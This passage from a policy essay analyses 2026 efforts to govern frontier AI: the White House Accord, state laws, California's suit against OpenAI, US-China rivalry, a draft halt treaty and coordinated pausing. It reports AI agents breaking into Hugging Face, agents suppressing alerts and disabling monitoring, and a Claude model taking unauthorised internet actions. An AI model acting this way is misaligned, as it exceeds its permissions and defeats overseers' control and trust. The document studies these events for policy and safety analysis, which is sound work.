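The companies also pledged to keep their models from hacking into other systems, a clear response to the summer's incidents, and to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies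 over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. The auditors' work has no deadline.

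These dates work a little like a common rule, because each company knows that five others have accepted the same timetable, and a missed deadline would be easy to notice. But hiring an auditor costs much less than delaying a model. An auditor who found a dangerous fault could report it to the board, but only the company could decide to stop. The Accord also leaves out some developers, including Amazon.

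The White House AI task force seemed unlikely to lead to stronger federal rules, because one of its purposes was to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The article relays a newspaper report that the task force had 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI.

### State laws and California's suit

Three states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets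 fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

These laws bind every large developer they cover, which is an improvement on voluntary promises. However, a developer that publishes its framework, reports its incidents and passes its audit can carry on, because the laws don't require it to get permission to train a model, use it internally or release it. A $1 million fine would also matter little to the company in the earlier example, which stood to earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a system early.

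The reporting rules would also miss many useful warnings. The rules in California and New York set the harm threshold so high that, as Booth reported, they did not cover even the July attack. August argues that a reporting system exists to catch near misses, like the one at the university.

California has instead tried to change OpenAI's behaviour through the courts, where its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta argues that this made OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the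 public. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

This suit comes closer than any other American measure so far to a power to stop a model. A judge who accepted Bonta's case could forbid OpenAI from training or testing certain models until it had better safeguards. The legal theory doesn't require agreement that the models were misaligned, so a court could act while experts disputed what the incident meant. But a judge might order only better containment, and the case could take years.

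The order would also bind only OpenAI. A company spokesperson complained that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That is a poor excuse for bad security, but it points to a weakness in using lawsuits to coordinate an industry. A company that has to slow down alone falls behind its competitors, which a common rule should prevent. Still, if California won, other developers would know that they could be sued next.

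Bonta also relied on information OpenAI had published, including its admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Courts need such evidence, but if voluntary disclosures are used against developers in lawsuits, developers have a reason to disclose less. Compulsory reporting then becomes more important.

### A comparison with Europe

European law offers both remedies in dispute in Washington. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so people harmed by a defective program do not have to prove that its maker was careless. This is close to what Sacks recommends, but stricter.

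The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the European market. No American agency has this power under the measures described above. The Commission could keep a dangerous model from European customers, but it could not stop a company in California from training the model or using it there.

Europe has not solved the information problem either. August notes that the Act's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, and that a harmless near miss would not count even then. She proposes that governments register frontier models before deployment, set a fixed legal deadline for reporting incidents, and require independent audits that cover test environments. She doesn't ask anyone to slow down, because she thinks any company or country that stopped first would lose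 too much. OpenAI's short pauses suggest that she is too pessimistic about companies, at least for pauses of a few weeks. Her measures would be useful either way, since a government can hardly enforce a halt without knowing which models exist and what they have done.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would do much more. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

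1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
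3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei argues for compulsion because, even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company to put the public at ...". His second principle would give the government the power that existing American measures lack.

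| Measure | Whom it covers | Can it stop training or internal use? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | No | No |
| State reporting and audit laws | Large frontier developers | No | No |
| California's suit | OpenAI | Possibly, if a judge orders it | Possibly, if a judge orders it |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | No | Yes, in the EU |
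| Amodei's proposal | Frontier developers in the US | Yes | Yes |

Some critics think even this is too weak. Mowshowitz supports much of it, including Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. But he disputes its assumption that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If he is right, a law that requires models to be tested one at a time and lets most of them through would regulate the race without making it safe. People who want a long halt also find the proposal too weak, since Amodei still opposes one.

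Others think the proposal is too strong. Sacks had already rejected an approval process in September. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a piece for the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's ideas have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Officials with the power to block training could abuse it to punish a company they disliked or protect one they favoured. Amodei recognises this danger and asks for a well-defined process that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process would make the power safer but slower to use, which could matter a great deal if a dangerous model were already training.

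### Why public concern may not become a rule

Public opinion is not the obstacle. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

But a poll of this kind doesn't measure how much people would give up for slower progress, or whether the issue would change their vote. Politicians also can't infer from it which law to pass, because respondents may be worried about job losses, privacy, cyberattacks or extinction. Congress could address several of these concerns without limiting the training of any model. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy whom Stanton interviewed, expects the new Congress to focus on national security and on AI that could break into banks and governments. She also sees some hope for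 a national privacy law.

The benefits of a slowdown would be spread across the whole public, while a few companies and their investors would bear much of the cost. Those companies can afford to lobby on every clause of a bill that most voters will never read. This is another collective-action problem, because each citizen gains little by campaigning alone.

The November elections may have changed the situation somewhat. Democrats take control of the House and Senate in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Cohen thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Parthasarathy is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans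 have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

Even if Congress overrode a veto, the president's administration would be responsible for enforcing the law. If it still regarded the fears as a panic, it could choose not to use its power to block a dangerous model.

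## Why rival states may not restrain each other

Even a government willing to block dangerous training could not order another country's developers to stop. Each government has to decide how far to restrain its own developers without knowing what the others are doing, and a state that guesses wrong may lose more than market share.

### The security dilemma

Two neighbouring countries can end up arming against each other even if neither wants a war. Suppose one buys tanks in case the other attacks. The other can't be sure what the tanks are for, so it buys some too, and the first country concludes that it was right to worry. Both have spent a lot of money and neither is safer. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Robert Jervis gave the best-known analysis of it in *Cooperation Under the Security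 Dilemma* (1978).

Jervis compared cooperation between rival states to a stag hunt. Two states may both prefer to disarm together, yet each may keep its weapons because it can't be sure that the other will disarm, or that the other's next leader will keep the agreement. This fear is hard to dispel because states have no common enforcer. A company that suspects its rival of breaking the law can go to a regulator or a court, but the nearest equivalent for states is the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A state therefore tends to prepare for what its rival could do, whatever the rival says it intends.

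The security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can then protect itself without matching everything its neighbour builds. It is also milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, for example, so a state that builds one gives its neighbours little cause for alarm. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attackers have the advantage and offensive preparations look the same as defensive ones.

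Outsiders can't easily tell defensive AI from offensive AI. A model that finds software flaws for an owner to repair can also find them for an intruder, and a data centre looks the same from a satellite whether its users are designing medicines or planning cyberattacks. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of weaknesses months before anyone could download a similar model. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even if defenders eventually win, there will probably be a period when AI can exploit systems that nobody has yet repaired.

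### Suspicion between Washington and Beijing

The response to Amodei's September proposal to slow down AI illustrates the dilemma. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days Trump had called the idea a conspiracy that benefited China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment. European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

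Both sides have military reasons for suspicion. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026) describes reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably doubt that an American slowdown would extend to secret military work. On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says attackers are using them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

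The economic stakes are large too. The Chinese commentator 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, writes that every major country now treats AI as high ground to seize before others do. A halt would also tend to preserve countries' current ranking in AI. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an article on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* (求是网), cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Governments elsewhere might see a halt as a way to keep them behind.

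Secrecy adds to the doubt. Estimates of China's lag depend mostly on released models, but developers also use models they haven't released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. Suppose American analysts think China is probably six months behind but see a one-in-five chance that a secret project has already caught up. Cautious planners will prepare for the secret project. Chinese planners will do the same, and each side will see the other's preparations as evidence of a race.

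### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement could survive some suspicion if each side could check on the other. In the earlier assurance games, the confidence an actor needed in its rival ranged from 29% when the risks were high to 87% when they were lower, so fairly crude inspections might be enough when the risks are high but not when they are lower.

Chips are a natural starting point for inspectors because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and the supply chain for new ones is concentrated. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory, but finding those already sold is harder. The draft agreement proposes combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It doesn't rely on voluntary declarations, because each side would assume the other was hiding some chips. Even if a country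 had a million chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could still support a large training run.

Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, but knowing where one is doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese organisations can rent computing power in other countries, which is why the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict their access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Inspectors would therefore need access to customer records as well as to the buildings.

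To police training runs, inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running a finished one. The two can look alike because, in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times before the developer's software adjusts it, so much of the computing resembles ordinary use. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually record what the chips are doing. Until those devices are reliable, the draft agreement would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. A government might refuse this because it fears the inspectors would also learn commercial or military secrets.

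Companies' internal use of AI is probably the hardest to check, because a finished model can write code or plan cyberattacks without a new training run. Evaluators embedded in the companies would help. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank and its supervisor answer to the same government. The United States would be very unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator into a company whose engineers work with the National Security Agency, and China would have similar objections to an American one. Each country might accept evaluators from a neutral state, or let its own evaluators share only a limited set of findings, but the other side would then learn less.

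Researchers could also discover more efficient training methods without using many chips. The draft agreement would address this by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which may be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This approach would work less well in a country that imprisons people for revealing state secrets.

### A draft treaty

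Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the draft in November 2025. They wanted to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and start as the only members of its executive council, which other countries could join later. Scher and his colleagues kept the council small so that it could change the rules quickly.

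The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, known as FLOP. They also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the limits work out as follows:

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed with 16 H100s |
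|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than two years |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum under these limits. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

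A low limit also gives inspectors more to find. At the same speed, about 400 hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month. They would have cost around $12 million in 2025, a small sum for a government.

The draft also restricts some AI research, because better methods would gradually make a limit on computing power ineffective. If the operations needed for a given level of performance fall to a third every year, as an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues suggests, 16 chips that would take two years to train a forbidden model today could match it in about 27 days three years from now. Some advances come suddenly, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, which by one estimate brought a sevenfold improvement by itself. The research rules would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used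 only approved methods.

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Those that joined could receive security guarantees and computing power for permitted uses. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then could use "other means at their disposal", a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or military strikes. The plan depends on restraining outsiders. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else did.

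The threat would be credible against a small country. But if the United States or China broke the agreement, no third party could easily punish it, so the main deterrent would be that its rival would start racing again. The rival could do so quickly because the draft leaves existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to let people keep the benefits of current AI and rely on inspections.

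They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computers. But they argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

The draft treaty may already be partly out of date. Its limits cover training, on the assumption that governments would act before anyone built a model able to automate much of AI research. Once such a model exists, Scher and colleagues write, governments would have to control its use as well, which requires more intrusive inspections. By September 2026, Amodei thought AI's growing ability to build its successors was already the main reason progress had accelerated. A treaty drafted now would probably need the controls on internal use that this one was designed to avoid.

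### What the United States should do about China

Amodei would not sign such a treaty under present conditions, because he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In a paper about the competition with China up to 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules for it. The company attributes the democracies' large advantage in computing power to innovation and American export controls. Amodei would use part of that advantage to slow down at home. He would also seek a safety agreement with China, but he wants to keep the export controls during the talks.

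The AI Futures Project thinks this would not buy enough time. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement, and the group regards Scher's draft as one possible model. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

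A pause would be more convincing than a speech, but it would also use up the lead. If the United States paused while six months ahead and talks failed after five months, it would have one month's lead left and little room to resume slowly. Roussel and colleagues found that racing is hardest to avoid when two states are nearly equal, so a failed pause could leave both in a more dangerous position. A pause would work best if Washington could tell early whether China was willing to negotiate.

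Critics reject both plans. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models on which everyone else builds, and that a slowdown would hurt the United States in both contests. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models, and notes that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. Developing countries that build on such models could come to depend on China.

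That is a real cost of slowing down, though downloads measure popularity, not how close a country is to superintelligence. The argument about superintelligence also holds only if whoever builds it first can control it. If it is misaligned, the United States gains nothing by building it first, because it would lose control of it. A critic who expects alignment to be easy can reasonably worry more about who builds it first.

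Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, that governments should take Anthropic's concerns about AI seriously but not use them as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the contest with Beijing.

Much of this dispute depends on unsettled questions, including how long alignment will take. If researchers needed three more months, the United States could probably take them without China's agreement, but no plausible lead would cover ten years. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the six months Scher and colleagues expected from an American halt, so his plan depends on export controls lengthening the lead or on China slowing down too.

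People also disagree about the size of the lead, partly because they measure different things. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making advanced chips. 周 concludes from the test results of models such as Kimi K3 that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. Both could be right, since Chinese developers may get more from weaker chips or use foreign ones.

China's intentions are even harder to measure. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry Anthropic. Chinese companies sound more eager. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea".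 jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but have thought less about superintelligence. If so, they may race without believing they are taking a great risk, and evidence of the danger could change their behaviour more than threats would.

### What the two governments did in 2026

Trump answered CEOs' calls for an AI slowdown by saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). On 24 September, while Xi Jinping was in Washington for a state visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relays a Bloomberg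 report that Trump expected no new guardrails from the summit.

The visit led the two governments to agree to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving each other early warnings. Amodei welcomed the channel. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted a Chinese analyst who thought working-level contacts could make relations more stable.

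*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the agreement's AI channel to a nuclear hotline. A hotline can stop two governments from misreading an emergency, but it does not reduce the number of missiles. The AI channel likewise leaves both countries free to train whatever AI systems they like. It could still help prepare for a halt, because Scher and colleagues also propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building. Before the summit, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). They would need such a definition before they could set any limits.

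凤凰网 reported that China's economic planning agency had announced in early November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Chinese law can bind developers outside American jurisdiction. But a safety standard may not limit how capable a model becomes, and a national law doesn't give the United States a way to check whether Chinese companies obey it.

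Later that month *Qiushi* published an essay whose warnings resemble those of Western researchers. According to the digest on its website, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The digest also warns that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can handle such risks alone. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is good evidence that people close to the Party leadership take the danger seriously, but jacquesthibs notes that it may express only the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

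Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent explained that humans would always take part in major military decisions involving AI. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, includes Xi's general appeal for human control but not the promise about military decisions.

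Such a promise could help prevent an accidental war. It would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had ordered a military operation. It also does not restrict military or civilian AI development. When Bessent described the agreement in an interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That week the Commerce Department had also tightened its chip restrictions, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) considered a threat to the improvement in relations.

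By the end of November, both governments had publicly accepted that AI could be dangerous and that humans should control it. They had also begun to talk, which makes it easier for each to learn what the other believes. Neither had offered to stop or slow anything if the other did the same, although the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from six American companies.

### How an incident could speed up the race

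Bessent treated cyberattacks carried out with Chinese AI as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government could react to a misaligned system the same way. When seven hundred agents break into a company, that is evidence that the technology is powerful as well as dangerous, so defence officials might conclude that they need such agents before an enemy has them.

In the two-actor model, this could cancel out the effect of a warning. Raising the risks from 5% and 8% to 20% and 30% turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game while the gain from being ahead, *g*, stayed at 10. If the incident also persuades both governments that being ahead is worth 25, continuing alone yields 25 − 20 = 5, compared with 0 for a joint halt. Each government would then break the halt, and they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma even though both thought the danger had greatly increased.

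The incident might have the opposite effect on *g*. Armies want weapons that obey orders, and agents that attack the wrong target could start an unwanted war. Much depends on whether officials think the fault is easy to fix. If they do, they may still see the agents as powerful weapons. A lead in building such agents is worth much less if officials believe nobody knows how to control them. The dispute about what caused the July attack therefore matters to governments as well as companies.

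Governments might also respond by moving AI work into secret programmes. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security. The *Washington Examiner* linked the restrictions to a hacking incident involving China. Keeping a dangerous model away from attackers can be sensible, but secrecy makes it harder for a rival to tell whether development has slowed.

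The events of 2026 don't show whether incidents push rival states more toward cooperation or competition. Washington and Beijing set up their incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, but they continued to compete. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) considers significant global cooperation unlikely before major incidents occur, which leaves open the possibility that a worse incident would lead to it.

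An incident could do the most harm if a government mistook it for an attack by its rival. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If an American company's AI agents had escaped into a Chinese power grid instead, Chinese leaders might have had to decide how to respond before the US government knew what had happened. The new channel would let US officials explain once they found out, but Chinese leaders might not believe them.

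## Agreements made before an incident, and the record of past accidents

After an incident, developers and governments have to work out, often in a hurry, what went wrong and whether they can trust their rivals. They could settle some of these questions beforehand, when it is harder for anyone to write rules that favour themselves because nobody knows whose system will fail or who will be in the lead when it does.

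### What a promise to stop can do

Suppose two developers each promise to halt after a serious incident if the other halts too. In an assurance game, these promises may be all they need, because neither would want to restart once both had halted. The promises only have to make each developer confident enough in the other to halt. Even at risks of 12% and 13%, where a developer must be 87% sure that its rival will halt, a promise with a 90% chance of being kept is enough.

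In the prisoner's dilemma, at risks of 5% and 8%, a developer that restarts alone gets 5 instead of 0. Each developer therefore has a reason to break a promise to stop once the other has kept it, and since both know this, neither should rely on the promise. They could agree on a penalty for cheating. If cheaters were certain to be penalized, the penalty would only have to be slightly more than 5, less than half of what a government would need to make a developer halt while its rival continued. But the penalty would only turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so the two would still have to stop at the same time.

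Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in July 2026 as a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone might be safer if all slowed down but any company that slowed alone risked defeat. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game, in which a simple promise could do a lot of good.

If each developer promises to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. Their agreement needs a trigger that both can see, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, and a deadline for stopping after it happens.

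### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a plan of this kind in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, helping to make biological weapons, or gaining power in ways the developer did not intend.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones it has already released, and stops publishing related research.
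3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. The others improve their own precautions where necessary.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test the model failed.

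Pauses agreed in advance would start only when somebody found a specific danger, whereas a general moratorium stops everyone for a fixed time. Researchers could then study the dangerous model itself instead of a toy version. Because every developer would have to pause if one company's model failed a safety test, each would want its rivals' models to pass and would have a reason to share safety research.

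Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer pause:

| Version | Why developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when to resume | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer | Profit may outweigh the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | The other developers | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
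| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Developers may not want to give one auditor so much power |
| Pausing requirements | The law | A regulator | The regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

They think the law should eventually require pauses, but they find the mutual auditor especially promising in the meantime. The auditor could tell every developer about a failed test without the developers talking to each other, which might reduce the antitrust risk.

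Alaga and Schuett acknowledge problems with their scheme. They don't say how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. A company might trigger a pause dishonestly, either to hold its rivals back if it was leading or to catch up if it was behind. Developers might train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. If researchers kept improving their algorithms during a pause, capabilities could jump when it ended. Alaga and Schuett also admit that nobody had tried such a scheme, so the case for it rests on what seems plausible.

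Their doubt that a pause would let China catch up is less convincing now. One reason for it was that they thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models that might anger the Communist Party. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones, so even a short pause that left out Chinese developers could erase much of the others' lead.

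### What it would have required in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test of dangerous capabilities, the kind of test that the plan begins with. A break-in at an outside company by 700 agents should have exceeded any threshold. Under the plan, OpenAI would have had to stop training its research model. It would also have had to restrict access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, because copies of it had apparently joined the attack.

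Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would have learned of the attack by 21 July, when OpenAI announced it. They would then have had to stop developing and releasing similar models and restrict access to those already in use. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models by their design, size, training data or computing power. Many frontier models resemble each other by those measures, so the companies might have had to suspend much of their business. If "similar" meant having the same fault, each company could have replied that the problem came from OpenAI's own training run.

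Anthropic, at least, could not have kept giving that reply for long. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July. In one, a misconfigured outside test environment allowed internet access. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it wasn't. Both companies thought their reinforcement learning was partly responsible. A rule pausing the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning at every frontier developer would therefore have targeted a suspected cause, and would have been much cheaper than stopping everything.

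The two companies did something like this separately. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and also paused outside hacking tests of those models. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August. But each was responding mainly to its own incidents, and the public learned of Anthropic's pause only around the end of August, when most of the work had resumed and it was too late for rivals who hadn't already known about the pause to join it.

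The industry already had something close to a mutual auditor. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that only one organisation, ARC Evals (now called METR), seemed able to do the job. In 2026, METR staff investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic agreed to let METR review its own incidents. But METR had no power to order a pause at either company or at any other.

Even a fully enforced plan would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't notice it until it was over. The plan would have helped companies afterwards by setting out what they should do next. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, as wanting "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

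### What happened to the promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to PC Gamer, the original version stated that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety measures fell behind its models. This promise did not depend on rivals pausing too, but it had an exception.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, show how the exception grew. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also let Anthropic loosen them if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

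On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective-action problem and argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund mention another justification, which is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a costly pause.

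Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer saw any value in such promises from AI companies. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, also disliked the change at first but came to think honesty was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think something was lost, because an actual pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act.

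The policy in force during the July attack replaced the old promise with three that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
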